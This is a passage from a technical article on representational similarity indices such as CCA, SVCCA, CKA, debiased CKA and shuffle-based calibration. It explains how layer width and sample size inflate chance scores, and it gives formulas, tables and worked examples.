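| 1,001 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 1,201 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 3,001 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 6,001 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

### Which indices and which layers

Both CCA summaries return 1 when the wider layer spans all n − 1 dimensions, because its space then contains the narrower layer's. PWCCA also returns 1 in this case, as it does for orthogonal matrices, although the theorem does not cover it.

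For regression, the predictor's width matters. If the predictor spans all n − 1 dimensions, R² is 1 on the examples used for the fit. A narrower predictor with p neurons still has an R² of about p/(n − 1) on an unrelated target. With 1,000 images, predicting a 512-neuron reference network from a 2,048-neuron model gives an R² of 1. Predicting an unrelated 2,048-neuron model from the reference network gives about 512/999 = 0.51.

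The theorem doesn't apply to CKA or Procrustes distance because they lack the invariance it assumes, but the matrix sizes still affect the CKA between unrelated layers.

Convolutional networks often have layers with more neurons than there are examples, as Chen, Lu and colleagues note in *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective* (2021). The main reason is flattening. Kornblith and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Its first two layers have only 16 channels each, but flattening turns these into 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 neurons. Later convolutional layers have 8,192, 4,096 and 2,304. The 10,000 test images are too few for the first two layers, and with that many images, 6,385 correlations between a pair of 8,192-neuron layers must equal 1. Kornblith and colleagues therefore compared layers on the 50,000 training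 images, to give the CCA methods a better chance. Chen and colleagues compared flattened layers on 500 images, too few for CCA at any convolutional layer of that small network, but they used CKA and an index of their own, and the theorem doesn't affect either.

The same problem arises with language models when a researcher records one vector per text. Models with seven or eight billion parameters typically have a hidden width of 4,096, and with 1,000 texts CCA between any two such layers is 1. With the same number of texts and a width of 768, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, 537 of the 768 correlations must equal 1, and unrelated layers score about 0.77 on the mean squared correlation. Treating every token as an example helps a great deal. CCA worked reasonably well when Kornblith and colleagues compared Transformer encoders on 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences.

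### The case for keeping the invariance

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, chose CCA because of the same invariance that causes the trouble. They wanted an index that ignores differences a later layer can undo. A fully connected layer computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β its offsets, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with layers that differ by an invertible linear transformation, and CKA may score such a pair of layers far below 1.

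Some theory supports this view. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) considers two models with similar output distributions and examines how far their embeddings are from being invertible linear transformations of each other. Its guarantee of similarity requires the models' outputs to agree more closely when the representations have more dimensions.

Kornblith and colleagues object that training is not invariant to these transformations. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks with different random starting points develop similar large principal components. CCA weights all components equally, so two networks that match only in their largest components can get the same score as two that match only in their smallest.

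This is a disagreement about what similarity should mean, but Theorem 1 is a problem on either view. Two networks are interchangeable in Raghu and colleagues' sense only if a single A works for every input. When p ≥ n, some A turns X into Y on the n examples even if one network is trained and the other is random, but that A will generally fail on new inputs. A CCA score of 1 between wide layers is therefore no evidence that a following linear layer could compute the same function from either one.

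### More examples or fewer neurons

Adding examples keeps the invariance and removes the correlations that must equal 1, but the remaining bias shrinks slowly. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (Song, Schreier and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulation with two sets of 20 variables and only three nonzero correlations between them. Even with 200 samples, ten per variable, the other 17 estimates were too far above zero for anyone to count the real correlations by eye. Ten examples per neuron would require more than 160,000 images for the first layer of the small CIFAR-10 network, over three times its training set. Kornblith and colleagues consider it unnatural for an index to need more examples than the network was trained on.

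The width of a convolutional layer can be reduced before computing the similarity index. Raghu and colleagues treat each pixel position as a separate example, which turns 10,000 images and 16,384 neurons into 10.24 million examples and 16 neurons. They recommend this only for comparing the same layer in two versions of a network, where the positions correspond. Neighboring positions also see overlapping parts of the image, so the extra examples are far from independent. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, average each channel over all positions, which discards where in the image a feature appears. When they compared networks of different widths, they also sampled 128 channels from each so that differences in size would not affect the result.

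### Truncation

If SVCCA keeps r₁ components from one layer and r₂ from the other, no correlation has to equal 1 if r₁ + r₂ ≤ n − 1, where n is the number of examples. The usual rule of keeping enough components to explain 99 percent of the variance does not guarantee this, because that number depends on how evenly the variance is spread across components. Even when the condition holds, unrelated layers score higher if SVCCA keeps more components. With 1,001 examples, two unrelated layers will have a mean squared correlation of about 0.05 if it keeps 50 components from each, and about 0.45 if it keeps 450. A ranking of models by SVCCA can therefore partly reflect how evenly their variance is spread.

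Raghu and colleagues projected a 512-neuron layer onto the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest when comparing two trained copies of the network. The network kept nearly all its accuracy, which suggests that a layer needs few directions. But SVCCA truncates each layer before it ranks directions. The truncation selects directions by their variance within one network, and these may not be the directions that the two networks share.

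Song and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 30 samples of two 20-variable data sets. The sets shared three signals, and each had two stronger signals of its own. The correlations were roughly right when five components were kept per set, too high with more, and too low with fewer. The paper also proves that no individual correlation can fall when SVCCA keeps more components.

Researchers choose the cutoff in different ways. Song and colleagues mention 70 percent of the variance as a rule of thumb, and Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, keep the top ten components. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) calls the number of components a user-defined hyperparameter. Kornblith and colleagues tried several thresholds on their convolutional network,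 and none revealed its layer structure. Song and colleagues instead use a statistical test to estimate the cutoffs and the number of shared signals together. Their method assumes that the two data sets share only a few signals, which may not be true of two networks trained on the same task.

The cutoff matters even more for the SVCCA variant in *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), which sums transformed correlations, ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), instead of averaging the raw correlations. The transform is infinite at ρ = 1, so a single shared dimension makes the sum meaningless.

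### Held-out regression

With regression, a researcher can fit the coefficients B on some examples and compute R² on others:

held-out R² = 1 − ‖X_new − Y_new B‖² / ‖X_new‖²

A wide predictor no longer gets a perfect score automatically when R² is measured on new examples, because coefficients that fit chance patterns predict those examples badly. For 600 unrelated Gaussian neurons and 1,000 fitting examples, R² is about 0.6 on the fitting examples and about −1.5 on new ones.

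If the predictor has fewer neurons than there are fitting examples, held-out R² is invariant to invertible linear transformations of Y. It also tests directly whether one linear map works for new inputs. If the predictor has more neurons, infinitely many choices of B fit perfectly, and the software picks one, usually the smallest. That choice depends on the scale of Y's directions, so the invariance is lost. Once the predictor has more neurons than there are fitting and held-out examples combined, Theorem 1 implies that an invariant score would be the same for every Y of full rank, so a score must give up the invariance to distinguish between them. The method also requires holding out some examples, and its score depends on how many are used for fitting.

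### Canonical ridge

Canonical ridge is CCA with a penalty κ on large weights. Kornblith and colleagues write it in terms of the overlaps between principal directions that also appear in the formulas for CCA and CKA. A direction of X with eigenvalue λᵢ gets the weight aᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), and a direction of Y with eigenvalue μⱼ gets bⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ). One normalized version is

ridge index = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σaᵢ² √Σbⱼ²)

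At κ = 0, every weight is 1, and the index equals the mean squared CCA correlation multiplied by √(p₁/p₂). As κ grows, the weights become proportional to the eigenvalues, and the index approaches linear CKA.

In the network Z′ = [x 10y], whose shape neuron is ten times as strong, color has eigenvalue 4 and shape has eigenvalue 400. The index between the color neuron x and Z′ is 0.71 at κ = 0, 0.45 at κ = 4, 0.10 at κ = 40 and 0.02 at κ = 400. It approaches the CKA value of 0.01 as κ grows.

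Any positive κ breaks the invariance, so Theorem 1 no longer applies, but a κ far below the smallest eigenvalue barely changes the CCA score. The right size also depends on the units. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies the eigenvalues by 100, so a penalty that was large before may have almost no effect. A researcher could choose κ by its performance on held-out examples, but Kornblith and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that the resulting score would be biased by the sample size. They add that choosing the penalty this way makes it less clear what "similarity" means. Linear CKA, at the large-κ end of the range, has no penalty to choose.

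## Computing the score of unrelated matrices

Linear CKA is 0 only if no neuron of one network correlates with any neuron of the other. In a finite set of examples, even independent neurons almost always correlate slightly by chance, and these correlations cannot cancel because CKA adds up squared covariances. Two unrelated matrices therefore get a positive score on average, which can come close to 1 when the layers are wide. You can calculate this chance score before running any comparison.

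### The chance score of CKA

Let X and Y be n by p₁ and n by p₂ matrices whose entries are all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA divides ‖YᵀX‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖, so we need the expected size of each part.

Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products of independent variables. Every product has mean 0 and variance 1, so the square of the sum has expected value n. There are p₁p₂ entries:

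E‖YᵀX‖² = n p₁p₂

The p₁(p₁ − 1) off-diagonal entries of XᵀX also have an expected square of n. Each of the p₁ diagonal entries is a sum of n squared normal variables, with mean n and variance 2n, so its expected square is n² + 2n. Together they give

E‖XᵀX‖² = p₁(n² + 2n) + p₁(p₁ − 1)n = n p₁(n + p₁ + 1)

The same holds for Y with p₂. Dividing the first result by the square roots of the other two gives

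chance CKA ≈ √( p₁p₂ / ((n + p₁ + 1)(n + p₂ + 1)) )

This calculation approximates the mean of a ratio by the ratio of the means, which is accurate for large matrices because the numerator and denominator barely vary from draw to draw. Centering the columns replaces n with n − 1 and changes the score by less than 0.001 at the matrix sizes below.

The formula is older than CKA's use on neural networks. Smilde, Kiers and colleagues wanted a single number for comparing genomics data sets, which often have far more variables than samples. In *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data* (2009), they found that the RV coefficient (the statisticians' name for linear CKA) was too high on such data. With 20 samples and 100 variables per data set, the formula gives 0.83. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) describes a simulation in which Smilde and colleagues gradually increased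 the correlation between two initially uncorrelated matrices, and the RV coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99.

For two unrelated layers of equal width, the chance scores are:

| Width of both layers | 1,024 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

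To keep the chance score at 0.05 or below, a researcher needs about 19 examples per neuron, or nearly 78,000 for layers of width 4,096.

A high chance score can mislead comparisons because it differs between models. Suppose a researcher uses 1,024 examples to compare a reference layer of 1,024 neurons with two models that are unrelated to it. One model is 768 neurons wide and scores 0.46, and the other is 4,096 neurons wide and scores 0.63. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the wider model is more similar to the reference. Repeating the experiment with new random matrices will not expose this mistake, because the standard deviation of each score is below 0.001 and the wider model scores higher every time.

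Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, ran this kind of comparison over a much larger range. They kept one random matrix at 1,024 by 1,024 and widened the other from 10 columns to 250,000. According to the formula, the score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Adding more columns to the second matrix cannot raise the score above 0.71, because the first still has only 1,024. The score approaches 1 only when both matrices have many more columns than examples.

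### Wide random layers as orthogonal inputs

As random layers get wider, their representations of different examples become closer to orthogonal. CKA is always 1 when the examples are exactly orthogonal, so the chance score moves toward 1 as the layers widen.

The same drift affects networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers of equal width p in which each neuron of X has a correlation ρ with its counterpart in Y and with no other neuron. With unlimited examples the CKA would be ρ². With a fixed number of examples, they prove, it tends to 1 as p grows, whatever ρ is. The calculation of expected values used above also gives the scores along the way:

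expected CKA ≈ (nρ² + p) / (n + p)

This is an average of the true value ρ² and 1, with weights n and p. For ρ = 0.5, the true value is 0.25. With 1,024 examples, the expected score is 0.33 at width 128, 0.63 at width 1,024 and 0.92 at width 8,192. Unrelated layers of width 8,192 score 0.89, so they appear far more similar than related layers of width 1,024. Among layers of the same width, the order is still correct, since 0.92 exceeds 0.89 and the random variation is tiny, but a reader who sees only these two scores would be unlikely to guess that one pair is related and the other is not.

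Statisticians found the same problem with distance correlation, an index designed to detect both linear and nonlinear relationships. It takes the Euclidean distances between examples, centers the rows and columns of each distance matrix, and compares the two matrices much as CKA compares Gram matrices. With unlimited data, it is 0 only if the variables are independent. But *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) showed that for a fixed number of examples, it tends to 1 as the dimensions grow, even under independence, again because all examples end up about equally far apart. In the paper's illustration with 30 examples and independent uniform variables, it was 0.43 in one dimension, 0.94 in 32 and 0.998 in 1,024.

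*Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (2019) explains why the two indices behave similarly. In high dimensions, the quantity underlying distance correlation is approximately a constant times the sum of squared covariances between the variables of the two data sets. That sum is the numerator of linear CKA. The paper proves the same for HSIC with nonlinear kernels, so a nonlinear version of CKA probably does not avoid the problem. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, CKA with a Gaussian kernel also rose with width for unrelated matrices.

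### Real activations and effective dimension

The table describes layers whose variance is spread evenly over all neurons. In trained networks a few directions often carry most of the variance, and the chance score is then much lower. The general formula follows from writing CKA in terms of principal directions, as before:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Suppose the two networks are unrelated in the sense that every orientation of X's directions relative to Y's is equally likely. Each vⱼ has length one and lies in the (n − 1)-dimensional space of centered columns. Its squared overlaps with n − 1 perpendicular directions in that space add up to 1, so each overlap is 1/(n − 1) on average. Substituting this value gives

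chance CKA = (Σλᵢ)(Σμⱼ) / ((n − 1) √Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²) = √(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1)

where D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two representations. The widths p₁ and p₂ have disappeared. They matter only through their influence on D.

*Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (Bavaud, 2022) proves that this mean is exact and derives the variance. The argument does not require normally distributed activations. Josse and Holmes give the same mean for a different definition of "unrelated", in which the rows of one matrix are randomly reordered, and credit the result to Kazi-Aoual and colleagues (1995).

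We can check the formula by hand on the four pictures of red and blue circles and squares. The color neuron x and the shape neuron y each have an effective dimension of 1, so the formula gives a chance score of 1/3. There are six ways to assign two values of 1 and two of −1 to four pictures. Two of them match the color split, one with the sign reversed, and have a CKA of 1 with x. The other four have a CKA of 0, so the average is 2/6, which agrees with the formula. For x and the two-neuron network Z, whose effective dimension is 2, the chance score is √2/3 = 0.47. Their actual CKA is 0.71, only 0.24 above chance.

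For independent Gaussian activations, D is close to (n − 1)p/(n + p), and the general formula reduces to the earlier one with centered columns. A layer of 1,024 such neurons has an effective dimension of about 512 on 1,024 examples. If both layers have an effective dimension of 20, the chance score is 20/1,023, or about 0.02, even if they have thousands of neurons. Bavaud's variance formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.0014, so a CKA of 0.05 would be more than 20 standard deviations above chance. A CKA of 0.80 between two wide layers with evenly spread variance could be due to chance alone.

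A single strong direction is enough to make the effective dimension D small. Suppose that one neuron in a layer of 4,096 carries half the variance, and that the other neurons are independent and share the rest equally. The sum of squared variance shares is slightly above 0.5² = 0.25, so D is about 4. With 1,024 examples, the chance score between two unrelated layers like this is 0.004. If the researcher first divides each neuron by its standard deviation, a common preprocessing step, all neurons have equal variance, D rises to about 820, and the chance score rises to 0.80. The researcher therefore has to compute D from the matrices that go into the index, after all preprocessing and on the same examples.

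Low effective dimensions shrink the differences in chance scores, but those differences can still produce a false ranking. With 1,024 examples and a reference with D = 100, two unrelated models with D = 20 and D = 300 have chance scores of 0.04 and 0.17. The model with more evenly spread variance scores higher, even if it is narrower. Differences of this size matter when the models' actual scores are close.

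There is some evidence that width still affects the chance score in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 images. Models in a family differed in width but shared their architecture, training data and objective. For each pair, they shuffled the examples to estimate a score that unrelated representations would rarely exceed. This score rose consistently with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88). The correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect, which depends on the effective dimensions of the particular layers.

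Neuroscientists often call D the participation ratio. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that an error in the opposite direction also depends on D. When an experiment records only some of the neurons, a version of CKA already corrected for chance comes out too low, especially for high-dimensional representations.

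### Chance scores of the other indices

The first of Gröger and colleagues' two propositions about chance scores concerns the numerator of CKA. For independent activations with unit variance and no correlation between neurons, the expected sum of squared covariances is p₁p₂/(n − 1). This is also the chance score of linear HSIC, which has no denominator to limit it. With 1,024 examples, this score is 16 for two layers of width 128 and 1,025 for two layers of width 1,024. They conclude that CKA's chance score grows in proportion to p/n, but this holds only while p is well below n, since CKA cannot exceed 1. The models in their main experiment have between 0.19 and 8 neurons per example, and for Gaussian activations the full formula gives chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89 over that range.

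Their second proposition is that the mutual k-nearest-neighbor score of unrelated representations is k/(n − 1) on average. For any example, the k neighbors in Y are a random choice from the n − 1 other examples. Each of the k neighbors in X is among them with probability k/(n − 1), so that is the expected share in common. This chance score depends on k and n, but not on the width or effective dimension. With 1,024 examples, it is 0.01 for k = 10 and 0.10 for k = 100. Neighbor scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same k and the same number of examples.

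The chance score of regression R² and of the mean squared CCA correlation stays at p₂/(n − 1) even when the variance is uneven. For two unrelated layers, each with 768 neurons and an effective dimension of 20, the chance score on 1,024 examples is 0.02 for CKA and 0.75 for the mean squared CCA correlation.

In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the mean CCA correlation of unrelated matrices peaked when the width p reached the number of examples n, then fell roughly as n/p. This is probably because the program divided the sum of the n − 1 correlations, all equal to 1, by p instead of n − 1. If so, we can't learn anything about the networks from a falling CCA score in this range either.

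RSA on Euclidean distances needs no correction for width. It correlates two lists of distances, and correlation subtracts the mean of each list, so a large distance common to all pairs of examples has no effect on the score. Gröger and colleagues found scores near zero for unrelated matrices of every width they tried.

The Procrustes distance changes with the width of the matrices, and whether it rises or falls depends on normalization. Klabunde and colleagues generated random matrices with 1,000 rows and between 10 and 3,000 columns, and compared each with a rotated copy with added noise. As a baseline, they compared each matrix with a copy whose rows they had shuffled. The distances rose until the matrices had as many columns as rows, then stayed flat. For unrelated Gaussian matrices with 1,000 rows, the distance works out to about 135 at 10 columns, 380 at 100 and 710 at 1,000 or more.

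Much of that rise occurs because wider matrices have larger norms. Dividing each matrix by its norm reverses the trend, so unrelated wide layers look closer together than unrelated narrow ones. The distance between unrelated matrices is then 1.35 at 10 columns, 1.21 at 100, 0.71 at 1,000 and 0.41 at 3,000.

The table gives chance scores for two Gaussian layers of equal width on 1,024 examples.

| Index | Chance score | Width 128 | Width 1,024 |
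|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | √(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1) | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Linear HSIC | p₁p₂/(n − 1) | 16 | 1,025 |
| Regression R², mean squared CCA | p₂/(n − 1), at most 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbor, k = 10 | k/(n − 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RSA, Euclidean then Spearman | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance, unit norms | falls with width | 1.19 | 0.71 |

All these values are for a single pair of layers. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which raises the chance score further because the highest of many random scores exceeds their average. Gröger and colleagues prove that the increase is at most proportional to σ√(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs and σ measures the random spread of a single score. This bound grows slowly with M, so σ matters more. Two unrelated Gaussian layers of width 8,192 have a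 CKA of 0.89 on 1,024 examples, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.0002. Taking the highest score from 16,384 such pairs, the number for two models with 128 layers each, adds less than 0.001. The increase is larger for indices that vary more from draw to draw and for studies with few examples. It is also larger when the layers differ in effective dimension, because the search then tends to pick the pair with the highest chance score.

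## Shuffling the examples and correcting for chance

The formulas for chance scores apply only to particular indices, and most make assumptions about the data. Shuffling gives the chance score of any index on the matrices being compared. Randomly reordering the rows of Y means that row i of X and row i of Y no longer belong to the same input, but leaves everything else about the two matrices unchanged, including their widths and effective dimensions.

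### The shuffle test

1. Compute the score s(X, Y) with the rows in their correct order.
2. Keep X fixed, put the rows of Y in random order, and recompute the score. If the study reports the best match among many layers, repeat that search too, with the same new order for every layer.
3. Do this K times.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one (for a distance, at least as low), and compute p = (1 + count)/(K + 1).

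If the two matrices are unrelated, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores, so p falls to 0.05 or below at most 5 percent of the time. The added 1 counts the real order as one of the possible orders. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(K + 1), which is 0.005 for 200 shuffles and 0.001 for 1,000. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) uses 1,000 shuffles to test the CKA between a sender and a receiver network.

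Statisticians have long tested the RV coefficient, their name for linear CKA, this way. Josse and Holmes note that trying all n! orders takes too much computation above about 15 examples, so most programs sample orders at random. They also warn that a shuffle must move whole examples. In a Gram matrix, this means applying the same new order to the rows and columns, because scrambling individual entries tests something else.

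The test takes little compute for indices that compare examples, because the program computes each Gram matrix once and then only reorders its rows and columns for each shuffle. Gröger and colleagues measured 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for 200 shuffles of linear CKA on one older graphics card. CCA and Procrustes distance take longer because each shuffle needs a new matrix decomposition.

The test doesn't work with very few examples. For the four pictures of circles and squares, the color neuron has a CKA of 1 with itself, but 8 of the 24 possible orderings of its values also give a CKA of 1. The exact p-value is therefore 8/24 = 0.33, even though the match is perfect.

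### Scores that shuffling cannot change

Reordering the rows of Y multiplies it on the left by a permutation matrix P. P is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so if Y is orthogonal, PY is too. An index that is constant on orthogonal matrices, or depends only on their dimensions, therefore gives PY the same score as Y. All K shuffled scores equal the real one, so p = (1 + K)/(K + 1) = 1, even when X and Y are the same matrix.

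CCA on very wide layers behaves the same way. Reordering the rows doesn't change how many dimensions the columns span. If Y's centered columns span all n − 1 dimensions, PY's do too, so every canonical correlation is still 1 and p is 1.

The test needs no algebra, so it also works on an index whose formula nobody has analyzed. If a score does not depend on how the examples are paired, shuffling cannot change it. But rounding may make scores that should be equal differ in their last digits, and the p-value then depends on rounding errors, so it is safer to also check the spread of the shuffled scores. A spread of zero, up to rounding, means that the index ignores the pairing on these matrices.

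A small p-value shows that two representations are related, but not how strongly. For example, if two layers each have 8,192 Gaussian neurons, and each neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart, their CKA on 1,024 examples is 0.92, against 0.89 after shuffling. The shuffled scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so p takes its smallest possible value. With a correlation of 0.1, the CKA would be only 0.001 above the shuffled scores, but that is still more than five standard deviations, so p would almost certainly be the same.

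### Brain recordings against image networks

Murphy and colleagues used shuffling to test whether CKA between brains and networks reflects responses to the same images. They took brain recordings from the THINGS project, in which people looked at photographs of objects. Three people had fMRI scans, which track blood flow, for 720 images. Three others had MEG recordings, which pick up magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854 images. Murphy and colleagues compared each layer of two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with the recordings in the correct order, the same recordings shuffled, and a matrix of random numbers of the same size.

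Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both networks, whether or not the recordings were in the correct order. For fMRI scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the correct order scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one. For MEG, the two orders scored the same. Debiased CKA, a corrected version, was zero for shuffled recordings and random numbers, and slightly positive for fMRI in the correct order. It was also zero for MEG in the correct order, although Murphy and colleagues expect that more data or different preprocessing would make a relationship easier to detect.

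Debiased CKA also stayed at zero on the random matrices of growing width that inflate ordinary CKA.

The correction also changed the scientific result. Earlier studies had found that early visual areas resemble the early layers of image networks and that later areas resemble later layers. Only debiased CKA reproduced this pattern. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the images, the scores between V1 and the first three layers of ResNet18 fell gradually. For the left parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, debiased CKA had shown no similarity, and shuffling did not change the scores from either version of CKA.

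Murphy and colleagues noticed that ordinary CKA gave different scores to shuffled recordings and random numbers, even when the random numbers had the same mean and standard deviation as each voxel (a small volume of the scan). They suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general pattern typical of brain data. A simpler explanation is that CKA's chance score depends on effective dimension. Real scans have a lower effective dimension than independent random numbers because their voxels are correlated with one another, and shuffling doesn't change this.

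### How debiased CKA works

CKA's numerator, before centering, has two parts. With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ,

⟨K, L⟩ = Σᵢ KᵢᵢLᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

The first sum uses the diagonal entries, which compare each example with itself. Kᵢᵢ is the squared length of the response to example i, so every term is positive however the examples are paired. For unrelated layers of independent Gaussian neurons, Kᵢᵢ averages p₁ and Lᵢᵢ averages p₂, so the first sum averages np₁p₂. The second sum averages zero, so the expected numerator is also np₁p₂.

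Deleting the diagonal after centering removes most of the error, but not all of it, because centering has already spread the diagonal over the other entries. Smilde and colleagues' modified RV coefficient drops the diagonal in this way, and Josse and Holmes report that Mayer and colleagues later found a remaining bias. Debiased CKA therefore deletes the diagonal first and centers afterward:

1. Compute K = XXᵀ and set its diagonal to zero.
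2. Let rᵢ be the sum of row i and t the sum of all entries. For i ≠ j, compute Aᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)). Leave the diagonal of A at zero. Every row of A now sums to zero.
3. Compute B from Y in the same way.
4. The unbiased estimate of HSIC is Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (n(n − 3)).
5. Debiased CKA is Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

The estimate in step 4 comes from Le Song and colleagues (2012). For a fixed set of neurons, its average over random samples of inputs equals the value for the whole population of inputs. Debiased CKA is the cosine of the angle between A and B, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

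The average debiased CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly zero for any two matrices. Shuffling rearranges the off-diagonal entries of B without changing ‖B‖. Over all shuffles, each Aᵢⱼ is paired with every off-diagonal entry of B equally often, and those entries sum to zero. A clearly nonzero average therefore points to an error in the code. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) includes a check of this kind, with 25,000 examples and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons. The debiased CKA of shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054.

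For the four pictures, the color neuron and the shape neuron have a debiased CKA of −0.5, compared with an ordinary CKA of 0. The debiased score is negative because the pictures combine colors and shapes evenly, so the two neurons overlap less than two random splits of four pictures would on average. The color neuron and the two-neuron network have a debiased CKA of 0.5, compared with an ordinary CKA of 0.71.

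The correction matters most when layers are wide and examples are few. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared different language models before and after pretraining, and found that ordinary CKA can substantially overestimate their similarity in this setting and that debiased CKA corrected the error.

Despite its name, debiased CKA is a biased estimate of CKA, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They instead study the squared distance between the two centered Gram matrices, which does have an unbiased estimator. This distance is not normalized, so it depends on the scale of the activations.

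### Why orthogonal inputs give 0/0

For orthogonal inputs, K has the same number c in every diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. Step 1 deletes the only nonzero entries, so A = 0, ‖A‖ = 0 and the score is 0/0.

Centering the activations first makes no difference. It turns every off-diagonal entry into the same number, b = −c/n. Each row then sums to (n − 1)b and the whole matrix to n(n − 1)b, so step 2 gives

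Aᵢⱼ = b − 2(n − 1)b/(n − 2) + nb/(n − 2) = 0

An undefined result is correct here because every pair of examples is related in the same way, so there is no pattern to compare. The score is undefined even if only one of the two matrices has orthogonal inputs.

Software may hide the problem, because rounding can leave entries near 10⁻¹⁶ in A. Dividing one set of rounding errors by another can then give any number from −1 to 1. Before trusting a score, a researcher should check that ‖A‖ is not negligible compared with ‖K‖.

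When inputs are only nearly orthogonal, small off-diagonal entries can still carry information. In the example where matching neurons have a correlation of 0.5, debiased CKA averages about the true value of 0.25 at every width, while ordinary CKA rises toward 1 as the width grows.

### A calibrated score for any index

Most indices have no formula like the one for debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues use the shuffled scores to correct any index that has a known maximum, s_max. They sort the K shuffled scores and the real score together, from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201 scores. The calibrated score is

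s_cal = max( (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0 )

The corrected score is 0 for any raw score s up to the threshold τ and 1 for a perfect match. For an index with no maximum, such as linear HSIC, the corrected score is max(s − τ, 0).

For the pair of related layers at width 8,192, s is 0.9167 and τ is about 0.8891, so the calibrated score is 0.0276/0.1109 = 0.25. This equals the true CKA, and not by coincidence. The expected CKA in this example is (nρ² + p)/(n + p), and the chance score is p/(n + p). Using the chance score as the threshold gives

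(nρ²/(n + p)) / (n/(n + p)) = ρ²

The actual threshold lies slightly above the chance score, which lowers the result a little. Gröger and colleagues likewise found that calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely in simulations.

The table compares the corrections on 1,024 examples with 200 shuffles.

| Pair of matrices | Ordinary CKA | p-value | Debiased CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
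| Orthogonal inputs, identical or not | 1 | 1 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| Unrelated, width 8,192 | 0.89 | any value equally likely | about 0 | 0 in at least 95% of cases |
| Related (ρ = 0.5), width 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Related (ρ = 0.5), width 8,192 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On orthogonal inputs, every shuffled CKA is 1, so τ = s_max = 1 and the formula gives 0/0. Gröger and colleagues set the calibrated score to 0 whenever s does not exceed τ, so a program that follows their rule returns 0 here, even for a matrix compared with itself. A user could mistake this 0 for a lack of similarity, so the spread of the shuffled scores is worth reporting too.

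To check for false positives, they drew unrelated matrices from normal and heavy-tailed distributions, with 128 to 4,096 examples and 128 to 2,048 neurons. The method declared at most 5 percent of the pairs similar. To check that it could still detect real similarity, they added a shared signal of a few dimensions and varied its strength. The detection rate rose quickly as the signal grew stronger. When noise overwhelmed the signal, the uncorrected scores were still about 0.4 to 0.6, while the calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

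The threshold settled after about 50 shuffles, and they recommend at least 200. They also tried measuring the distance from the shuffled mean in standard deviations, but this worked less well for indices such as CKA, whose shuffled scores can be skewed and close to the maximum.

### When the neurons are a sample too

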